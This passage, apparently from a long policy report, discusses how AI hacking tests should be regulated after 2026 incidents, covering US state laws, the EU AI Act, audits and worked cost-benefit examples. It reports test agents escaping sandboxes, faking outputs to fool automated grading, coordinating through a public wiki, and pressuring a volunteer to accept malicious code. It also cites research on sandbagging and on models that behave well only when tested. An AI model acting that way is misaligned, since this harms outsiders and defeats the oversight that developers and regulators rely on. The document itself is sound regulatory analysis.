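The most detailed joint standard so far is a set of ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published it on 16 October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

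The agencies want testers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit flaws in their controls, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Testers should have shutdown rules for monitor failures as well as agent misbehavior. Before restarting after an incident, they should confirm that monitoring, network limits and shutdown controls work, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the remaining risk. The practices also cover near misses, which would help show whether spillovers are becoming more likely.

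The agencies encourage testers to share details with the public as early as feasible. But the Mitiga co-founder criticises the guidance for addressing the organisations that run agents and offering little to those that agents attack. The definition of an incident also excludes actions an agent takes because a hostile party planted instructions for it. An outsider could suffer the same loss from these actions as from those that count as incidents, so a tester's plan for notifying outsiders should cover both.

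NIST plans to update its general guidance on incident response and may revise its advice on keeping logs, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

Other groups have made less progress on containing tests. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that an international network of government AI institutes completed its first guide to good testing practice in July, but Anthropic and AISI had not yet disclosed their incidents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had issued papers on securing AI agents and responding to incidents, but its *Publications* list in September included none specifically about containing hacking tests. In October AISI set out the technical practices it considers most urgent and said it would develop them with industry.

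Irregular promised a white paper on running hacking tests safely, and OpenAI said it would take part. The paper does not appear to have come out by early December. Irregular had planned to use it to discuss standards for internet access, the area where testers still disagree most about how much realism is worth the risk.

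## Whether outside rules make testing safer or discourage it

Most of the precautions testers have adopted since July are voluntary, so a tester can drop them when a deadline is close or a rival pulls ahead. Some critics therefore want the law to set minimum conditions for testing and require testers to report what goes wrong. Peter Salib suggests in Frazier and colleagues' podcast that independent bodies should monitor the leading developers continuously, whether or not the developers agree. President Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

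People disagree partly about how testers would respond to a legal duty. It could make them more careful, but it could also lead them to run fewer tests or look less hard for harm they have already caused.

### What three American states require

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All three laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The text of California's law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

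1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" leads to actual harm. The law defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
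4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The laws differ more in their deadlines and audits. The table is based on the California text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and a summary of the New York law by the Washington law firm Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

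| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| When the clock starts | The developer discovers the incident | The developer has reason to believe that one occurred | The developer has reason to believe that one occurred |
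| Independent audit | None | None | Every year for large developers, from 2028 |

None of these laws requires a developer to isolate a hacking test. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The framework must also cover cybersecurity, but that part is more about protecting unreleased weights from theft and tampering than about protecting outsiders from the model.

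### Why the Hugging Face breach may not have been reportable

The breach of Hugging Face killed or injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubt that the breach met all of that category's conditions.

- **Deception of the developer.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means to complete the task. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before METR found faked outputs in the transcripts. That finding makes deception easier to argue. However, the agents were mostly trying to fool the automated marking, and a court might not count a marking program as part of a developer's "controls or monitoring".
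- **No evaluation designed to elicit it.** OpenAI was running an evaluation, but ExploitGym tests hacking on set tasks and is not designed to make models deceive their developer. The breach therefore arguably met this condition. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion in the statute is narrower than that.
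- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet. The breach caused limited financial harm, which is a long way from mass injury or a billion-dollar loss.

California officials reached the same conclusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local. The site reported that the law did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta either.

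This gap was partly deliberate. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, lawmakers narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause actual harm. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its author, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, but nobody can check how officials would have applied the bill.

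Arnold and Llerena also object that a developer has to determine whether a model was being deceptive, and what its behaviour implies about future risk, before it knows whether the law requires a report. Developers often cannot answer these questions until someone has investigated. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report when an incident is unexpected, reveals advanced ability in a field such as hacking, or exposes a failure of safety or security. The Hugging Face breach would qualify on all three grounds.

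Even when a company must report an incident, the regulator learns little. On California's form, the company gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. OpenAI voluntarily published far more. Arnold and Llerena want a regulator to learn how hard the sandbox was to escape, what the prompts said, how long detection took, and whether earlier incidents should have warned the company. The last question matters because OpenAI's warning signs went back to May.

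OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants California to strengthen SB 53. Its proposal would require developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would cover the training runs in which OpenAI's problems began, but it would not clearly cover AISI's most serious incident, in which an agent pressured a volunteer to accept malicious code and needed no confidential information to do so.

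### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires more of developers. Under Article 55, the provider of a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk" must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, and manage risks from its development as well as its use. The provider must also keep the model secure and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

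The code also encourages deeper outside testing, because it calls for developers to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues interpret this as three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only query the model and read its answers. At the middle, they can see some of its internal workings, and at the highest they have full access and can retrain it. The highest level might suit a model much more capable than its predecessors. Such a model could also do the most harm if a test went wrong, so a rule that requires more access should also require stronger containment.

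It is unclear how far the Act applies to tests of unreleased models. It covers risks from development, but it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A sealed test of a research model seems to be exempt. It is harder to say whether the test remains exempt if the model escapes, especially if the developer never meant to sell the model, as with the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

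In October, lawyers disputed whether the EU AI Act applied to intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, which the AI Office was investigating (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the matter as the first test of the rules' enforcement. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

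Two other OpenAI incidents show why the threshold for a "serious" incident matters. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed a report about DseWiki, a German site for software developers that its agents had used as a message board, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. OpenAI filed no formal report on the other incident, known as "RubyGems", and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require one. Neither incident is known to have involved a dangerous-capability test, but a tester would face the same uncertainty about what to report.

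The AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had already told the Commission about their July incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 29 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of which covered security and independent evaluations. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). The three laws' reporting rules give no American state an equivalent power.

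Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects orders to correct problems to be more common than large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance could hurt a company more than a fine.

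Outsiders have few ways to start this process. The AI Office's public complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider, and people who work with the provider can report it anonymously. If an agent attacked a volunteer's project during a test, the volunteer usually could not use either route.

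### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They promised to monitor their models during training and deployment and to ensure that the models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. At each company, an internal team, an independent outside auditor and a board committee are to check that these controls work.

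The promise covers what happened in the 2026 tests better than the state laws do because it applies even when no one is hurt, but it is not legally binding. The federal government's pre-release review of advanced models, which Trump ordered in June, is also voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. So two auditors could approve very different sandboxes, and a reader of their reports could not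 easily tell which company had taken more care.

Illinois will be stricter about who can audit developers. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor must be able to see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. However, the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's requirements and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

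The clear advantage of voluntary agreements is speed. The lawmakers who wrote the three state laws asked developers in September to negotiate a safety pact that third parties would verify, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They did not see the pact as a replacement for law. The Accord's auditors should be in place a year before Illinois requires any, so the Accord could at least show what a useful audit looks like.

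### How a rule can reward not looking

Under all three state laws, the deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one occurred. A developer that never searches its records may therefore never trigger the deadline. Anthropic found its incidents only because it decided to look for them.

Penalties can make this worse. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that its old records contain an unnoticed spillover. A search would cost $100,000 and would find any spillover. If there was a spillover and the tester doesn't search, there is a 10% chance that someone else will discover it. The penalty is $2 million, whoever finds it.

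| Rule | Expected cost of searching | Expected cost of not searching |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million penalty in every case | $500,000 | $40,000 |
| No penalty if the tester finds and reports the incident | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| As above, but a $6 million penalty if someone else finds it | $100,000 | $120,000 |
| No penalty for self-reports, and a 60% chance that someone else finds it | $100,000 | $240,000 |

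If the penalty is the same in every case, the tester saves $460,000 by not looking for incidents. Waiving the penalty for incidents the tester reports removes most of that saving, but searching still costs money, so the regulator must also make not looking more expensive.

A higher penalty for incidents that others find first would give testers a reason to search for incidents themselves, but it would also punish a tester that searched honestly and missed something, as Anthropic did in July. It is fairer to make discovery more likely. A regulator could do this by requiring testers to keep transcripts, protecting employees who report problems, and giving outsiders somewhere to send evidence. It could also require testers to search.

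The example leaves out reputation and conscience, which can push either way. Anthropic searched without any law requiring it to. But Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. NPR reports that California's lawsuit draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Another developer might conclude that it is safer not to count its own incidents. But California also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation, so the state is not simply punishing the company for being open.

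If a developer has disclosed no incidents, the public can't conclude that none have happened. KQED observed in July that Meta and several other developers had not disclosed any similar events. By 7 August, Meta had joined the list of companies whose models had compromised outsiders during tests.

Requiring developers to report their risk assessments can also discourage them from doing those assessments. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. A developer that carries out fewer or shallower assessments has less to report. Each developer must follow its own published framework, which limits how far it can cut back, but it also writes that framework. Arnold and Llerena warn that without minimum requirements, such a duty encourages companies to skip assessments or do them less rigorously.

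These are predictions about incentives, and there is little evidence yet on whether reporting rules reduce testing, because the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect and California's has not covered any of the known spillovers.

### Minimum standards, confidential reports and protection from penalties

A minimum testing standard prevents developers from gaining an advantage by doing less than it requires, because it applies to all of them. For dangerous-capability tests, it could specify which abilities to test before release, what containment to use, and how soon afterwards to search the records for spillovers. It needs to cover all three, because if it required only the tests, developers could comply while running them carelessly.

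A fixed standard would soon be out of date. New York has partly prepared for this by letting its new AI office write further reporting rules, including on what developers must disclose after an incident. Even an up-to-date standard will miss some failures. Salib supports investigations like those that follow plane crashes, but points out that an aeroplane does not try to cheat on its safety tests. Matt Fredrikson runs Gray Swan, which tests models before release. He said that even a tester following every best practice would probably need new ones, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

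Companies have less to lose by reporting honestly when their reports are confidential. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 its emergency office must publish a yearly summary that combines reports and leaves out names. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise some of their reports themselves. They would also let companies send a brief notice first and the details after dealing with the incident.

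Confidentiality has two drawbacks for outsiders. A yearly summary is no use to a company that needs to replace stolen credentials today, so the tester should have to warn each affected outsider directly, whatever it tells the public. Pooling reports can also hide a shared cause, because if three developers each report an attack on an unnamed website, a reader cannot tell whether it was the same website. The regulator therefore needs the names even if the public doesn't see them.

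A report that stays within one agency may also do little good. Arnold and Llerena want states to share reports with the federal government, which has more expertise in national security. They also note that the AI Act lets the EU exchange confidential information with other countries under an agreement.

American pilots and other aviation workers can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names from the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not fine or suspend someone for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

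A similar rule for AI tests could protect a tester from regulatory penalties if it had followed the standard, searched its records, warned the outsider and reported on time. The tester should still have to compensate the outsider. Protection should also depend on what staff did during the test, so a tester with a working alarm should not be protected if its staff let the run continue, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June.

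### When the tester is a government institute

The state laws require developers to report incidents. If AISI tested a model and a reportable incident followed, the developer would have to report it, but only after hearing about it from AISI. OpenAI says it waited six days to hear about AISI's July incident. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the US federal government, which could leave out some tests by American agencies.

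AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers answer to Parliament for what it does, but Parliament is not equipped to examine a sandbox. AISI investigated its own July incident and plans to bring in METR for an independent view. However, an organisation that invites its own reviewer can influence the scope of the review, as happened at OpenAI.

AISI also has several roles that can conflict. It runs tests, advises ministers on the results and is developing containment practices with industry. If those practices became binding, AISI would be judging companies by rules it helped write and might itself have broken. The EU's AI Office could face the same problem if it uses its power to evaluate models.

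Britain separates regulation from accident investigation in aviation. The Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines, while the Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates crashes and does not assign blame. A separate investigator for AI tests could examine company and government incidents under the same rules and set the scope of each investigation itself. Until such a body exists, a government institute could at least accept the deadlines that the law imposes on companies for reporting and for warning outsiders.

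### When developers depend on one evaluator

Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all used Irregular, and models from all three reached outsiders through its tests. A rule that applies only to developers would make each of them responsible for checking the same firm, and each might assume that another had already checked it.

A rule that applied directly to the evaluator would be more efficient, since one correction can protect outsiders from every customer's models. For example, according to Semafor's source, Irregular has cut off all internet access for the models it tests and will not restore it until it has a new process for containing them.

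A regulator might hesitate to suspend an evaluator that several developers rely on, because suspension could delay their releases or lead them to release models with less outside testing. The threat of suspension would then be weaker for that evaluator than for one that customers could easily replace. Heavy compliance costs could make the problem worse by driving out smaller evaluators.

There are few alternative evaluators at present. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have all turned to METR, for example. Salib says far too few people can carry out this kind of investigation, and wants public money to support more of them. Developers could also reduce their dependence on one evaluator by having a second firm inspect its set-up, which takes less work than building a second set of tests.

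### Accreditation, licensing and inspection

Regulators in other fields use accreditation, licensing and inspection to control risky work. Each would have caught different failures in 2026.

| | What the regulator decides | 2026 failure it might have caught | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Whether an organisation is competent to run tests | Irregular's open connection and its clash with a real company's name | Good procedures on paper may not be followed in every run |
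| Licensing | Whether a particular test may go ahead | AISI's decision to give its agents internet access without live monitoring | Delay, and the difficulty of judging a new model's abilities |
| Inspection | Whether a tester is doing what it promised | OpenAI's message board and its decision to let a run continue | Skilled inspectors are scarce |

Accreditation is the easiest outside rule to introduce. Many laboratories already follow ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for competence and impartiality. AI has the beginnings of an equivalent in AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations. Charnock and colleagues cite its requirement that evaluators get enough technical access to assess the system. To protect outsiders, accreditation would also need to cover containment, and it should apply to developers' own testing teams because the worst breach of 2026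 came from a developer's internal test.

Licensing gives outsiders more protection because someone independent considers the danger before the test starts. But even a week's review would take longer than the 48 to 72 hours in which developers typically want results from Irregular. A regulator could reduce the delay by licensing a series of tests at once. It would also need to define precisely which tests require a licence. Otherwise a developer could avoid the licence by running much the same hacking tasks as training, which is where OpenAI's agents first got out. Representative Ro Khanna has proposed a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, according to Mission Local, which could close that gap.

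Inspection deals better with what happens after a test begins. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants, and Salib proposes similar continuous outside monitoring for AI. An inspector at OpenAI in May could have asked why agents were leaving one another messages. But the inspector would also see trade secrets and dangerous methods, and might need software to read millions of transcripts. Salib notes that people disagree about whether inspectors should work for the government or for competing private firms. Private firms could grow faster, but they would need rules like those in Illinois to keep their pay from depending on a favourable report.

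A regulator could match these tools to the danger. It could require accreditation for anyone who tests capable models with safeguards off, and a licence only for tests with a path to outside systems. Inspectors could make unannounced visits to check that tests described as sealed really are. Developers would then have a reason to seal a test whenever they could, to avoid waiting for a licence.

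## How a regulator could weigh a proposed test

A regulator that licensed tests with a path to outside systems would have to decide which ones to approve. When Anthropic disclosed its incidents, it called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access adds against the risks. Methods from health economics and safety regulation could help, although all of them require judgement.

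### Comparing versions of one test

A regulator should ask how much each increase in the model's access during a test adds to the measurement and how much it adds to the risk. A developer might defend a hacking test on the open internet by saying that otherwise nobody would know how dangerous its model is. That defense compares the test with no testing at all, which makes almost any test look worthwhile. The developer could usually learn much of the same information from a sealed test or one with limited access.

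Value-of-information analysis can put a number on the measurement. As Jackson, Johnson and colleagues explain in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (2021), information is valuable because it reduces the chance of a wrong decision, and a study is worth running if that benefit exceeds its cost. For a dangerous-capability test, harm to outsiders is a further cost:

Net value = (expected loss without the test − expected loss with it) − cost of running it − expected harm to outsiders

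By this measure, a test has no value if its result would not change any decision. If a developer will apply its strictest safeguards whatever the result, the test cannot improve that choice, though it might still help other organisations decide how to defend themselves.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer is about to release a model that has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If the model is dangerous and the developer releases it with light safeguards, society loses 1,000 units. Heavy safeguards prevent that loss but always cause a loss of 100 units, partly because they also block legitimate users.

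Without a test, light safeguards have an expected cost of 20% of 1,000, or 200. Heavy safeguards cost 100, so the developer should choose them.

If the test never errs, the developer needs heavy safeguards only when the model is dangerous. The chance of that is 20%, so the expected cost falls from 100 to 20, and the test is worth 80.

Now suppose the test misses 5% of dangerous models:

- There is a 19% chance that the model is dangerous and the test detects it. Heavy safeguards then cost 100, which adds 19 to the expected cost.
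- There is a 1% chance that the model is dangerous and the test misses it. The loss is 1,000, which adds 10.
- There is an 80% chance that the model is safe. Light safeguards then cost nothing.

The total is 29, so this test is worth 71. By the same calculation, a test that misses 25% of dangerous models has a total of 65 and is worth 35.

The table treats these as three versions of one test and adds invented figures for the harm to outsiders.

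| | Sealed | Limited access | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| Value of the result | 35 | 71 | 80 |
| Cost of running the test | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of harming an outsider | 0.1% | 2% | 30% |
| Expected harm, at 100 units per incident | 0.1 | 2 | 30 |
| Net value | 29.9 | 64 | 45 |

The limited version is better than the open-internet version, although the open-internet version is still better than no test, with a net value of 45. Moving from limited to open access adds only 9 to the value of the result, so it would be justified only if it added less than 9 in expected harm to outsiders, and it adds 28. Moving from the sealed version to the limited one is much easier to justify, because it adds 36 in value and only 1.9 in harm.

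The example leaves out false alarms, which an open connection could make more common. A model that finds the answers online, as Kimi did, may look more skilled than it is. If the open-internet version wrongly flagged 12% of safe models, unnecessary heavy safeguards would add 9.6 to the expected cost and cancel the benefit of full access. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) warns that overly strict tests can also reduce trust in testing.

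A regulator could also weigh delay. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, compared ways of testing chemicals for toxicity. In their illustrations, speed had a large effect on a test's value, even when the faster test removed less uncertainty. If securing the open-internet version took two extra weeks and each week of delay meant losing 5 units, the 10 units lost would outweigh the extra 9.

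### How the answer changes with the inputs

As long as both versions are accurate enough to affect the decision, the extra value of the better one is:

Chance that the model is dangerous × (loss from a missed danger − cost of heavy safeguards) × difference in miss rates

For full access compared with limited access, this is 20% × 900 × 5%, or 9. The next table shows the values when one input changes at a time, before subtracting running costs and harm to outsiders.

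| Change to the example | Sealed | Limited access | Open internet | Extra value of full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 71 | 80 | 9 |
| 10% chance that the model is dangerous | 67.5 | 85.5 | 90 | 4.5 |
| 50% chance that the model is dangerous | 0 | 27.5 | 50 | 22.5 |
| Missed danger costs 500 | 60 | 76 | 80 | 4 |
| Missed danger costs 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Limited version misses 15% | 35 | 53 | 80 | 27 |

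A test's value is zero when a clean result is too weak to justify light safeguards. In the original example, heavy safeguards cost a tenth as much as a missed danger, so light safeguards make sense only if the chance of danger is below 10%. A clean result from the sealed test lowers that chance from 20% to about 6%, which is enough. If a missed danger costs 10,000, the chance must be below 1%. A clean result from the limited version lowers it only to 1.2%, so the developer should use heavy safeguards whatever the result, and the test has no value for this decision.

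A clean result also proves less when the harm is rarer. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 520 harmless answers in a row cut the odds that the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of about 14. The same answers cut the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by less than a quarter. A test also needs to tell dangerous models from safe ones, because a pass is no evidence of safety if both kinds would fail equally often.

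### Inputs that nobody can estimate well

A developer can make a fair estimate of what a test and its safeguards will cost. The miss rates are much harder to estimate, and the comparison between versions of the test depends heavily on them. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how well tests detect danger, but notes that accurate figures will usually be difficult to get. The evidence may show only which of two tests is more sensitive, and not whether internet access lowers the miss rate by five percentage points or by half a point.

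A model might also deliberately underperform, which Barnett and Thiergart call sandbagging. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) illustrates why this matters with a model that has an even chance of being misaligned and, if misaligned, misbehaves at random on 1% of tasks. After about 1,000 clean tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned model can recognise tests and behaves well only during them, the same clean record is almost no evidence that the model is aligned.

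The size of the possible losses is uncertain too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that estimates of rare, severe harms may have to rely on expert judgement because historical data is so scarce. The harm to outsiders is not much easier to estimate, since published incident rates differ by a factor of almost 2,000.

A regulator can partly avoid these problems by working out how large the harm would have to be to change the decision. In the original example, limited access is better than the sealed version unless the expected harm to outsiders from limited access is above 36, which is 18 times the estimate. The regulator doesn't need a precise figure if everyone agrees that the harm is well below that.

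The regulator can also check which version does best across many plausible sets of inputs. Ziosi and colleagues note that this approach is common in planning for climate change and disasters. With the harm figures from the first table, limited access does best in five of the six rows above. The exception is the row with a loss of 10,000, where the open-internet version does best only because it never errs, and it would be worthless too if it missed 5% of dangerous models.

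### Objections to adding up costs and benefits

A patient can accept the risk of an operation for its benefits, but outsiders have not agreed to the risk of a test. The company whose website shared a name with Irregular's fictional target, for example, had no such choice. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists consent as one possible condition for accepting a risk, and notes that the choice of condition can reflect an ethical view, which people rarely state.

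Consent is practical only when testers know who is exposed. They could ask the owners of ten approved sites, but not everyone on the internet. Even an owner's consent would not cover the site's users, such as the volunteer whom AISI's agent pressured on GitHub.

The people who gain may also never compensate those who lose. Economists often count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. In the example, limited access has a net value of 64, but an outsider who suffers an incident could lose 100 and gain very little, and liability would help them only if they made a claim.

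A regulator could instead give outsiders' losses extra weight. Limited access would still be better than the sealed version even if each unit of harm to outsiders counted 18 times. The regulator could also protect some groups more strictly. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American oil and gas facilities, which must meet tighter limits for risks to schools, hospitals and prisons. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* similarly accepts that society may want to control risks that offend its sense of fairness.

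Rare, large losses are a more technical problem, because they can dominate the sum. Suppose open access also creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a loss of 1 million units. This adds 10 to the expected harm, more than the 9 that open access adds to the value of the result. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it adds 100, more than the whole value of the test. Testers do not have nearly enough data to tell these two cases apart.

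*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) considers the most extreme case, an existential catastrophe. Its severity appears infinite, so even a negligible chance of one would outweigh any benefit. But missing a dangerous model could also lead to catastrophe, and with infinite losses on both sides, the calculation gives no answer.

Better statistics may not solve this. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method for limiting the chance of failures that testing has not revealed, but the method ignores how severe each failure would be. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions where safety is critical and uncertainty is high.

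### A precautionary limit

A precautionary rule could forbid any test that could credibly lead to a severe, irreversible loss until the tester had ruled out that outcome. The tester would have to provide the evidence, and the regulator would not need to estimate the probability of that loss.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows why waiting for evidence of harm can be a mistake. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University disagree with the precautionary approach. According to the paper, they argue that policymakers should not act on speculative estimates of future AI risks.

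Precaution can also support choosing the limited-access test. In the example, the sealed test is the cautious choice for outsiders, but it leaves a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous model with light safeguards, compared with 1% for the limited-access test.

A milder form of precaution is a safety margin. The European Union's code of practice requires a margin to cover weaknesses in tests and safeguards, though Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out. Whether a margin favors full access also depends on which estimate it is applied to. Assuming that the limited version misses 15% of dangerous models strengthens the case for full access, while assuming that containment fails more often weakens it.

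### A cap on the risk to any outsider

A cap limits risk regardless of the benefits. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per hour of flight. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

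This rule protects individuals from bearing a large risk for everyone else's benefit. But a cap on individual risk alone could make a more dangerous test look much safer if its risk is spread across many more outsiders. In the example, if the limited version's 2% risk falls equally on ten approved sites, each has a 1 in 500 chance of harm. If the open-internet version's 30% risk falls equally on a million organisations, each has a chance of about 1 in 3.3 million.

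The average also hides organisations with unusually high exposure, such as one that shares a name with the target. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), looks at hypothetical people at greatest risk, including people off-site, according to its *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*. A regulator of AI tests would need a second cap, on the chance of harming at least one outsider. It should apply to a developer's tests over a whole year, because small risks add up.

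Caps depend on estimates that a developer has a reason to keep low. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors or having different people estimate each step towards the harm. Until the estimates improve, they would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them.

An uncertain estimate can also leave a regulator unable to decide. Hagiwara and colleagues model a regulator that acts only when it is confident that the risk is above or below its target, and otherwise asks for more data. For a new AI model, collecting those data might require running the test that the regulator is considering.

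### A duty to keep reducing risk

British employers must keep many risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, this means they must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

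Suppose live monitoring would add 3 units to the cost of the limited test and save 1.5 units of expected harm by cutting the chance of harming an outsider from 2% to 0.5%. Neither a simple cost-benefit test nor the Hand formula would require the monitoring, but ALARP probably would, because a cost twice the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion.

HSE has no formula for when a precaution's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, but it expects companies to accept a higher ratio of cost to benefit when the risk is greater. It also ignores whether a particular company can afford the precaution. If several options are reasonably practicable, the company must choose the one with the lowest remaining risk, even if another is much cheaper. Koessler and colleagues note that critics find ALARP vague and think it can stifle innovation.

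The duty would not necessarily require every test to be sealed. HSE counts any risk that a precaution transfers to other people against the precaution's benefits. In the example, sealing the limited test would save outsiders 1.9 units but raise the expected loss from missed dangers by 40 units, from 10 to 50.

A regulator can combine this duty with a cap on risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major industrial hazards, says companies must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. Below that level, they must show the risk is ALARP. If the risk is broadly acceptable, following up-to-date good practice may be enough. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended this framework from nuclear power to other industries, so it might suit AI testing too. But the field has little settled good practice, so each test would need more individual judgement.

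### The rules applied to three tests

The next table applies the rules to the three versions in the example. Each test has two invented caps, a 1% chance of harming at least one outsider and a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming the most exposed outsider. Another assumption is that a failure of the sealed test would be unlikely to hit any particular organisation.

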